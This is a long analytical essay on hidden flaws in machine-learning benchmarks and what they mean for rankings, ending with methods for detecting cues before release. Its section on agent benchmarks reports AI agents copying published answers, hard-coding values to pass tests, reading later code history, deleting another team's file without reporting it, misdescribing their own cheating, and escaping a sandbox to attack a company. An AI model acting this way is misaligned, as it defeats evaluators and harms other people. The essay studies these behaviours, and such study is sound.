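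Habernal corrected faulty items within days of reading a complaint, but he and his colleagues suggested a mirrored test set without building one. Niven and Kao built one a year later, and they thanked Habernal for his comments on their paper. They asked researchers to adopt the mirrored data as the new standard.

Even when organizers can get new data for free, they have a reason to keep the old data, because scores on different data are not comparable. From 2009 the VOC organizers kept each year's pictures and added to them so that they could compare systems across years. ASVspoof used new data each time, and error rates for replayed speech fell sharply between 2017 and 2019. Nautsch and colleagues warned that the improvement was probably due to differences between the datasets. Keeping old examples avoids this problem but also keeps any artifacts they contain.

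Researchers also have a good reason to keep using VOC 2007, the edition with the copyright tags. Its test labels are public, so a researcher can test a system on its pictures as often as necessary and study every mistake. For later years, the organizers withheld the labels and scored entries on their own server. Access to the 2007 labels probably also helped outsiders find the tags.

Habernal and colleagues still had the argument task's scoring page open in February 2026, with the closing date listed as "Never". Researchers who want to compare a new system with the 2018 entries have to use the original test items, because those entries were ranked on them.

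## Did the hidden flaws make the rankings worthless?

Comparing a new system with the 2018 entries is useful only if their ranking is still informative. People who call a flawed benchmark worthless may mean that its scores were too high, that it ranked the systems in the wrong order, or that the field learned nothing from it. One of these claims can be true without the others. If a cue adds ten points to every system's score, every score is too high but the order is still right. The evidence for inflated scores is strong in nearly every documented case. Wrong orders are less common, and it is hard to find a contest from which nobody learned anything.

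### Damage from repeated testing

The first large checks on benchmark rankings were for overfitting, not shortcuts. By 2019, researchers had tested models for almost ten years on the same pictures from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The leading models might therefore have ranked highly because of quirks in those particular pictures.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets to find out. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the original creators had done. They chose pictures uploaded at around the same time and gave paid workers closely matching instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the larger collection behind the original. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the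 order of the models hardly changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The fall in accuracy has three possible sources:

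old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptation to the old pictures + difference between the two sets' sources + luck in drawing the new pictures

With 10,000 pictures, luck explains about one point at most. To separate the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer models tended to lose the least accuracy, though they came out of more rounds of testing on the same pictures and should have lost the most if adaptation were to blame. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The study could not rule out that repeated testing had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not change the rankings.

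Small differences in how the workers chose pictures seem to have mattered more. The workers had ticked the pictures that matched a class name. The models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test when given a set of pictures that 93 per cent of workers had ticked on average, and about 12 points lower on a set where the average was 73 per cent. The researchers had checked the labels in both sets. An ImageNet score is therefore a poor guide to accuracy even on very similar pictures, whether or not the model uses a shortcut.

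The same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They compared the scores contestants saw during the contest, which were based on the public part of the test set, with scores on the private part. In all but five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference across all submissions was within about two points. Of those five, one had not split its data properly at random, one used recordings from only seven people, and the other three had very small test sets. In the four contests with the most submissions, the difference among the top tenth of submissions was at most about one point.

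Sculley and colleagues cite this study as evidence that public scores predict the final order. Their claim goes slightly further than the study, which compared scores and deliberately left out changes of rank. When hundreds of entries are nearly tied, luck alone can move an entry far down the list.

A newer experiment did measure ranks, and went much further in misusing the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five datasets. For each of 40 combinations of model type and dataset, they repeatedly tried 30 random settings and kept either the one that did best on separate validation data or the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.8 points in the worst case, a small language model on an inference task. When every model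 had this advantage, it did little harm to the rankings. The order stayed the same on three datasets, and one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two. When only one model had it, the order changed in 18 of the 40 cases. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings at random probably understates what a determined contestant could do.

### Why a rebuilt test set keeps the cue

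None of these studies could have detected a shortcut. Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's procedure for collecting images as closely as they could, so any cue it had introduced into the old pictures was likely to be in the new ones. A cue that works equally well in both sets cancels out in their equation. The Kaggle comparison is even less able to expose a cue, because the organizers usually shuffled all the data before splitting it into public and private parts.

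ImageNet's creators had people choose its pictures by looking at them. Shirali and Hardt argue in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that this favored stereotypical, overly simple images. People also chose the pictures for the rebuilt set by looking at them.

Even test sets from a different source may leave the cue unchanged. Researchers have often found that models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on new data, and have concluded that harmful shortcuts are rare. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this pattern arises because the new datasets change many things about the pictures but not the correlations that harmful shortcuts rely on.

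When the correlations do change, models that do better on the original data can do worse on the new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases of this in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and in four of five other datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the effect deliberately, using handwritten digits whose color was weakly correlated with the right answer. When the training data had few wrong labels, models that did better on the original data also did better when the color was less informative, but when it had many, they did worse. The same reversal appeared in satellite images with wrong labels, but disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted every label.

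An average over a whole test set can also hide such a reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches new data for examples on which models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse. Such a search is bound to find a few examples by chance, but the groups it found had recognizable themes, and some contained more than half of the test set.

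### Do rankings carry over to different data?

A stronger test is to retrain the models on pictures that have as little as possible in common with the old ones. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each. They avoided ImageNet's classes, took the pictures from a huge web collection, and had software select them by their captions, with no human labelers. They trained nine well-known designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to recent ones, and gave each the same tuning budget. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet, but the nine designs finished in the same order.

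A model trained on ImageNet can carry ImageNet's cues over to the rebuilt test set. Training only on ImageNot rules this out, but ImageNot could have cues of its own, and designs that are good at picking up cues could have done well on both datasets. The result is also about designs, so it doesn't show whether any particular trained model is sound.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, got a less encouraging result. They took 19 models trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six practical tasks, four of them from Kaggle contests. Among models with more than 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy was associated with 0.29 more points on a task about proteins in cells, 0.11 more on identifying animals in wildlife photographs, and 0.05 or less on the other four tasks. In one of those four,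 classifying land use from satellite pictures, most models already scored above 99 per cent, so there was little left to gain. The task on diabetic eye disease did have room for improvement, since more training pictures and more varied ones raised the score, but newer model designs did not.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues also found clear upward trends when they included the weaker models, and the nine designs tested on ImageNot ranged from weak to strong. Both results would make sense if the early gains on ImageNet were useful almost everywhere and the later ones mostly helped with pictures from the web. Neither study tested for a particular cue.

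Some benchmarks deliberately include a known cue to compare methods for making models ignore it. Their rankings carry over poorly from one benchmark to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the rankings of methods on two popular ones, Waterbirds and CelebA, were only mildly similar. Results on Waterbirds and a third, NICO++, were negatively correlated, so a method that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

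### What happened when the cue was gone

In some contests, the systems kept their ranking when the cue no longer helped them. The three leading systems on SNLI stayed in the same order on the hard examples, which a classifier given only half of each example had got wrong. The five detectors of replayed speech also kept their order when Chettri and colleagues retrained them on trimmed recordings, although every error rate rose.

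A little algebra explains when this happens. Write a system's contest score as s + c, where s is what it would score without the cue and c is what the cue adds. Suppose system A leads system B by L points in the contest. Then

B is better without the cue if c_A − c_B > L

A cue that helps every system equally doesn't change the ranking. Among the replay detectors, the cues had lowered the leading network's error rate by 3.9 points and the runner-up's by 1.4. That 2.5-point difference was slightly smaller than the leader's 2.7-point advantage, so the leader stayed ahead by 0.2 points without the cues.

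The contest on unstated assumptions in arguments went very differently. Niven and Kao had tested only BERT on their mirrored data, where each argument also appears with the opposite claim and the opposite answer. In *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) got six of the contest entries running again and tested them on the mirrored data.

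| System | Place in the contest | Contest score | Reproduced score | Score on mirrored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIST | 1 | 71.2% | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| BLCU NLP | 2 | 60.6% | 64.2% | 46.6% |
| ECNU | 3 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 49.8% |
| NLITrans | 4 | 59.0% | 62.3% | 55.5% |
| SNU_IDS | 12 | 56.5% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| TakeLab | 16 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 52.3% |

GIST won the contest by more than ten points but scored exactly 50 per cent on the mirrored data, so its lead did not come from being better at working out arguments. Of the 15 pairs among the six systems, 11 changed order on the mirrored data, but most of the gaps there are small enough to be due to chance. Because s was close to 50 for nearly every system, the contest ranked them almost entirely by c.

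NLITrans, Niven and Kao's own entry, is an exception to Rodrigues and colleagues' conclusion that the systems did worse than the random baseline. The baseline of 52.7 per cent was one random guesser's score on the original test, and guessing on the mirrored data should give 50. NLITrans beat both figures, and its margin over 50 is about three times the typical random error for 888 items. Rodrigues and colleagues ran a smaller version of NLITrans than the one in the contest, because the original was too large to share.

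The reproduction also shows that a score can be repeatable without measuring what people think it measures. It came within 0.2 points of GIST's original score, but the contest's organizers had wrongly taken such results to mean that the task was feasible for current systems. The field did eventually learn from the contest, since Niven and Kao's work started from it. But outsiders could check the winner easily only because its builders had published their code, as just five of the 21 teams had.

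### Is it wrong to use the water?

The organizers of PASCAL VOC did not call it a fault when systems used water to recognize boats, but *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives a sea background for ships as an example of a spurious correlation. A pale shape in a blurry photograph is more likely to be a boat if there is water around it. If a contest scores only whether answers are right, there is no obvious reason to penalize a system for using this cue.

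Relying on the photographer's tag to identify horses is harder to defend, even if it works just as well within the dataset. Boats are used on water, so the two will appear together in most other collections of photographs. The tag was on the horse pictures because of who took them, and the correlation will disappear when the pictures come from somebody else.

How often a cue has to hold depends on the alternative. Suppose a system is right with probability a₁ when the cue holds and a₀ when it doesn't, and a rival that ignores the cue is always right with probability b. If the cue holds in a share q of cases, the system that uses it is more accurate overall when

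q > (b − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90 for a₁, a₀ and b, the cue has to hold in at least 86 per cent of cases. Water would probably meet that threshold in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it would fall far short in a search for stolen boats, many of which are on trailers or in garages.

But overall accuracy isn't always what matters. An app that misses a few boats in dry dock does little harm, but a medical system that fails whenever a patient comes from an unusual hospital makes all its errors on the same group of people. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that labels any animal on green grass a cow, and quotes Olawale Salaudeen, a co-author of the ImageNot study, saying that some critical uses need more protection against such mistakes. It also matters whether anyone has a reason to tamper with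 the cue, as a thief might by adding silence to a recording, which is easy to do.

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to settle such disputes by treating validity as a property of how people use a score, not of the benchmark. On this view, both sides can be right about the water. A high score can be a good reason to use a system for holiday photographs without being evidence that it recognizes boats by their shape. Before a score can justify using a system for a particular purpose, somebody has to show that the decision rule reflects the real costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and has no harmful wider effects. A leaderboard provides no such evidence, and contests seldom specify a use in enough detail for anyone to check.

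### The best case for rankings

The strongest defense of rankings is that they can help researchers decide which of two methods to develop further, even if the scores are inflated, as long as the inflation is similar for all the methods. Researchers should not have expected the scores themselves to carry over to new data, because accuracy falls whenever the data changes even slightly, with or without a shortcut. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that a different large dataset could have led the field to the same improvements as ImageNet did. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who reject broad conclusions from ImageNet's absolute scores, accept that its rankings can track engineering progress.

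I find this defense convincing for ImageNet, where the methods differed greatly in real ability and someone has repeated the comparison on very different data. It fails for the argument contest, where there was almost no real ability to compare. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which kind of contest they came from. The defense also applies only to choosing a method to retrain on new data. A hospital that buys the winning skin-lesion system gets it already trained, with any cues it has learned to use.

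## Are today's AI agent benchmarks any better watched?

A skin-lesion classifier gives one answer per photograph, and training has already fixed which cues it will use. Many of the systems that companies now rank against each other are agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work on a task over many steps. To repair a program, an agent might open dozens of files, run the program and revise its solution several times.

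An agent can take a shortcut through its actions as well as by exploiting a cue in the input. For example, it might find the benchmark's answers on a website and copy them. It can discover such a shortcut during the test, even if nothing like it came up in training, and may do so in one run but not the next. Holding out a test set doesn't help if the agent can reach the answers during the test.

Agents are easier to check in one respect, because they leave a step-by-step log of what they read, wrote and did. If an agent downloads an answer, the log will show it. The classifier that relied on the photographer's tag produced only a number for each picture, and researchers needed a special method to work out where the number came from.

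Training can encourage such shortcuts. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. The US standards institute NIST explains that a model may then learn to collect the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. People who test these models therefore have to consider loopholes in their own tasks too.

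### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. They made 21,730 runs for about $40,000 and published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). Reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person about 60 years of full-time work. The researchers instead used a language model to search 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks, about a tenth of the total, for particular kinds of behavior.

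In eight identified cases on AssistantBench, which sets tasks that require searching the web, an agent had found the official answer in a published copy of the dataset or in a research paper. Some agents also scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. SciCode requires agents to program scientific algorithms, and CORE-Bench requires them to reproduce published research results. On both, several agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests.

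Eight lookups are not many, and they may have been possible only because Kapoor and colleagues used AssistantBench's public questions. The official leaderboard uses private ones, so the lookups don't show that its ranking is wrong. However, the search may have missed some cases. The researchers read samples of the flagged logs and agreed with 87 to 100 per cent of the flags, but those samples concerned other behavior, such as whether agents had followed instructions. Reading flagged logs also can't reveal cases the search missed.

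The most serious flaw Kapoor and colleagues found was in the official code of TAU-bench, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether agents can handle requests from airline customers. The code included a ready-made agent that showed the model some worked examples before each task. They ran this agent with several models and spent about $1,000 before learning from the log search that the file of worked examples contained real test examples. They threw out all the results from this agent and acknowledge that they might otherwise have published inflated scores.

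This is an old kind of leakage, like the blanks the INFORMS organizers left in their hospital records. The file was part of the benchmark's public code, so anyone could have compared it with the test set. Kapoor and colleagues don't report how many examples had leaked or how much those examples raised the scores, so it is unclear how much the leak would have changed a ranking.

### Answers from a project's later history

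SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from real problems in 12 open-source software projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code as it was before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. The project's own programmers had already solved each problem, so their solution is in the project's later history. Some users of the benchmark noticed that agents could see parts of that history during the test.

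In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old logs for this and other shortcuts. It had run five models on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 had succeeded twice by reading a newer version of the code. Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes to some projects, but never at the solution to the task it was working on. OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real repairs.

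Five tasks out of 498 change a score by one percentage point. That would hardly matter when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but around the end of 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified was rising by only about one point a month.

CAISI found similar cases on two cybersecurity benchmarks. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks from past hacking competitions, GPT-5 successfully used published answers three times and o3 did so once. On CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a known weakness in software, but five models passed some tasks without using that weakness. Several models found the same loopholes, so the tasks were as much at fault as any one model.

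Models tried shortcuts much more often than they succeeded with them. For example, every model CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and every guess was wrong. A leaderboard doesn't show these attempts, because a failed shortcut scores zero, the same as a failed legitimate attempt.

Some people who run these tests now fix them before reporting new scores. CVE-Bench's developers released a version that closed several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes. CAISI also decided to revise its setup for SWE-bench Verified, which had given agents internet access so that they could install software. By contrast, the organizers of the 2017 contest on replayed speech released their corrected recordings after ranking the teams.

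### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because many of the tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI told other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that were not specified in the description, such as the name of a new function, so they could reject a correct repair. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

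Unlike shortcuts, which inflate scores, flaws like these make scores too low. The 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, so a system that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6 per cent, compared with the record at the time of 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and their answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then examined one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

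Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six points the record had gained in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may not have solved all of them from memory, since a good programmer can sometimes guess what a hidden test will require. But memory could explain a gain of that size, and it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether it did.

The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because OpenAI selected problems that its model often failed, and a test that accepts a bad repair produces a pass. Contestants who study only their system's mistakes miss shortcuts for the same reason.

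OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later in 2026 it withdrew this advice as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated check flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each of these and judged 249 to be broken. A separate review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks.

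This audit did look for tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered such tests the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, about 69 tasks.

The leading system's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, at most 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Lenient tests probably explain many of these, but they were the main fault in only 69. In the others, the system may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out, or the engineers may have been too strict.

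OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it published some of the flawed SWE-bench Verified problems in full, so anyone who can program can check them. It also criticized a benchmark it had created and retracted its recommendation, which organizers of older contests rarely did as openly.

### How often do agents cheat?

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted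 a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

These are some of the 20 models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps the scenarios secret so that they don't end up in training data. This is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether the scenarios are fair, whereas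 they could check the public pictures and labels of PASCAL VOC 2007.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a much narrower range in July. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any attempt to reach the goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, and the term does not imply an intention to deceive. All five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks made such attempts. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

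The two sets of rates are not comparable because the models, tasks and definitions were different. Neither shows how far cheating distorts a leaderboard. AISI reads the logs by hand before it publishes any estimate of a model's abilities, and to its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. A model that tries to cheat in one run out of seven can therefore still get a valid score if someone checks the logs. A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee a valid score either, because a model that never breaks a rule may still reproduce answers from its training data.

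The rates also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. AISI used a language model to search its logs and treats its figures as lower bounds. When AISI asked the models directly, they did not reliably report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human readers and language models can be unreliable judges of cheating.

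Some cases are easy to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack that month.

### Has discovery become faster?

The table compares how long flaws took to become public in older benchmarks and in agent benchmarks. The last column is the difference between the two years. For the agent benchmarks, it is an upper limit because somebody may have described the flaw earlier.

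| Benchmark | Flaw | Released | Made public | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Tags on horse pictures | 2007 | 2016 | 9 |
| COPA | Revealing words | 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| SNLI | Revealing words | 2015 | 2018 | 3 |
| Story Cloze Test | Style of the endings | 2016 | 2017 | 1 |
| ASVspoof 2017 | Digital silence | 2017 | 2018 | 1 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Length of silence | 2019 | 2021 | 2 |
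| SWE-bench | Later project history | 2023 | 2025 | 2 |
| TAU-bench | Test examples in the official agent | 2024 | 2025 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unfair tests, answers in training data | 2024 | 2026 | 2 |

Finding a flaw in one or two years is much faster than in nine, but most of that improvement came before agents. By the late 2010s, researchers were already finding flaws in language and speech data within one to three years, without any logs. In 2008, contestants found the patient-number flaw in the KDD Cup data while the contest was still running.

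The comparison also favors recent benchmarks, because it can include only flaws already found. A flaw in a 2024 benchmark that takes nine years to discover won't appear in a table like this until 2033. The agent benchmarks could have just as many flaws that take years to find as the older ones did.

Public records may help explain why flaws were found quickly. Without logs, Kapoor and colleagues would probably not have noticed the lookups, and CAISI could not have rechecked runs it had made for other purposes. But the PASCAL VOC pictures were public for nine years before anyone reported the tags, and the file with TAU-bench's test examples was public too. Somebody has to read the records, and until recently nobody could have read 2.5 billion tokens. OpenAI writes that flaws are easier to find than they were even recently because AI models can now help search for them. OpenAI sells such models,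 but its audit of SWE-Bench Pro and the log searches by Kapoor and colleagues support the claim.

More people are also looking for flaws now, some with large budgets. OpenAI's first audit took at least 828 reviews by engineers, and its second took 1,430. Several governments, including those of the US and the UK, have institutes that test AI models, whereas the people who found the older flaws were mostly small groups of academics. One reason for the extra effort is that more depends on the scores. OpenAI uses them to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so a misleading score could distort that decision as well as a ranking.

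Scrutiny may not be keeping up with the number of models. Some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Larger tests are also becoming too expensive. Kapoor and colleagues left one model out of a web-browsing benchmark because running it would have cost about $20,000.

The flaws people have found in agent benchmarks are also cruder than many of the older ones. Anyone who reads the relevant part of a log will understand that an agent has copied a published answer, while a few hundredths of a second of silence means nothing to someone who isn't looking for it. Crude flaws are easier to recognize once somebody looks, and a language model searching for them is more likely to succeed. They can still take a long time to discover, as the horse tags did despite being visible to the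 naked eye.

This third explanation is the least reassuring, because subtle cues may still be there. Suppose a programming benchmark contained mostly problems that need a change in only one file. An agent could score well by learning to stop after changing one file, but it would leave many real problems half repaired. Its log would still show it reading the code, making a sensible change and running the tests, as a careful programmer would.

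## Which checks on the data would reveal flaws before a contest opens?

A subtle cue like this one may not show up in logs, but it is in the data from the start. Organizers have all the data and labels before any contestant does, so they can look for cues before the contest opens.

### How to run a partial-input baseline

A partial-input baseline is a system that gets too little of each example to do the task. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build and test one. The organizer cuts every training and test example down to one chosen part of the input, trains a new model on the shortened training examples, and scores it on the shortened test examples. If that part contains no cues to the answer, the model should do no better than guessing.

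Hiding part of the input from an existing system, without retraining it, can miss flaws in the data. A model trained with premises may do badly without them, even if the hypotheses contain plenty of cues. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, trained BERT on complete SNLI examples and removed the premises only for the test. It scored 45.7 per cent. When Feng and colleagues trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, it scored 70.1 per cent.

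Many newer benchmarks have a test set but no training set. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the test questions into five groups. They train a language model on the text of four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score. They tried this on VSI-Bench, which asks about the contents and layout of rooms shown in videos. Without the videos, the model scored 24.7 before training and 42.7 after. One pattern it could learn was that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Running the procedure on all 5,130 questions took 36 minutes on one graphics chip.

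Testing the model without visual input, and without training it first, would not have revealed most of this problem. Before training, it scored 25.5 per cent on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 per cent on those in MMStar, a benchmark whose creators had already removed questions that language models could answer without the picture. Training raised the score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

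### What score should stop a release?

There is no agreed cut-off, but the score from guessing is a sensible place to start. If guessing gets a share g of the answers right and the test has n examples, luck alone will rarely take a baseline above

g + 3√(g(1 − g)/n)

For 1,000 questions with two choices each, this limit is about 55 per cent. A higher score should delay the release until somebody can explain it. The repaired Story Cloze data would have failed this check, because its limit would have been about 54 per cent and a classifier given only the endings scored 64.4 per cent.

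A score can be well above luck and still do little harm, so it also helps to know how much of a full system's success the baseline can match:

share = (partial-input score − chance) / (full-input score − chance)

In the contest on unstated assumptions, or warrants, the organizers tested a model that read only the warrants. On the development data, it scored 11.7 points above chance, which was 85 per cent of their best network's 13.8-point margin. That should have been enough to stop the release, even though the warrant-only model did no better than guessing on the test data. Organizers should run this kind of baseline on all their data and act on its highest score, because contestants will train on the part that contains the cue.

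The language model GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of questions about pictures in many academic subjects, without seeing the pictures. Training on MMMU's other questions barely helped the model that Brown and colleagues used, so they infer that GPT-4o relied mostly on general knowledge rather than on patterns in the benchmark. Organizers might accept reliance on general knowledge in a test of knowledge, but not in a test of vision.

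### What a low score leaves open

A dataset can pass a hypothesis-only check and still be trivial to exploit. Feng and colleagues showed this with two altered versions of SNLI. In one, they copied each hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each copy's premise with its label. A model that reads only the hypotheses can't beat chance on this dataset, but one that also reads the premises can copy the answers from them.

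Running a second baseline on the premises would expose that trick, so they also hid the label in a combination of the two parts. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F):

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains all three labels, so one code word gives no information about the label, but the two together determine it. A premise-only baseline and a hypothesis-only baseline would both score at chance, but a system with no knowledge of language could score 100 per cent.

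Real data contains weaker cues of this kind. When Feng and colleagues also gave their hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its score on SNLI rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent, cutting its errors by 15 per cent. For instance, the model had labeled "The young boy is crying" as entailment, but with the added word "camera" it correctly chose contradiction. In similar training captions, children near a camera were smiling.

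Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, accidentally created a stronger cue of this kind. To avoid the habits of paid writers, they had a program find pairs of similar sentences in news articles, and workers only labeled the pairs. A hypothesis-only model scored 38.8 per cent on the resulting test set, less than the 44.3 per cent it would have got by always answering "contradiction". But in the training pairs, the two sentences shared 47 per cent of their words when the label was entailment and only 22 or 23 per cent otherwise, compared with 24 and 18 per cent when workers wrote the hypotheses. A hypothesis-only model cannot detect this cue because it reads only one sentence of each pair.

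If organizers suspect such a cue, they can train a model on that cue alone, as Müller and colleagues did with the length of the silence. With photographs, it is harder to know what to withhold. The organizers of PASCAL VOC had drawn boxes around the horses, so they could have blanked out the boxes and trained a classifier on the rest of each picture. But both the photographer's tag and the hurdles would have raised the classifier's score, so somebody would still have had to look at the pictures to tell which was responsible.

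### Counting single cues

Simple counts can show which cue predicts the labels. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard for tests of language understanding: no single word should make any label more likely. If there are three labels, each should apply to a third of the examples containing any given word. They call a task that meets this standard a competency problem. They reason that a competent reader doesn't decide that a film review is favorable because it contains "amazing", since the word might follow "not" or be sarcastic.

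To find words that break the rule, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected without a cue. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, give counts that can serve as an example. In a sample of 8,500 examples from MultiNLI, "no" occurred 461 times in the hypotheses, 407 of them in contradictions. So p̂ is 0.883, p₀ is 0.333, and

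z = (0.883 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667/461) ≈ 25

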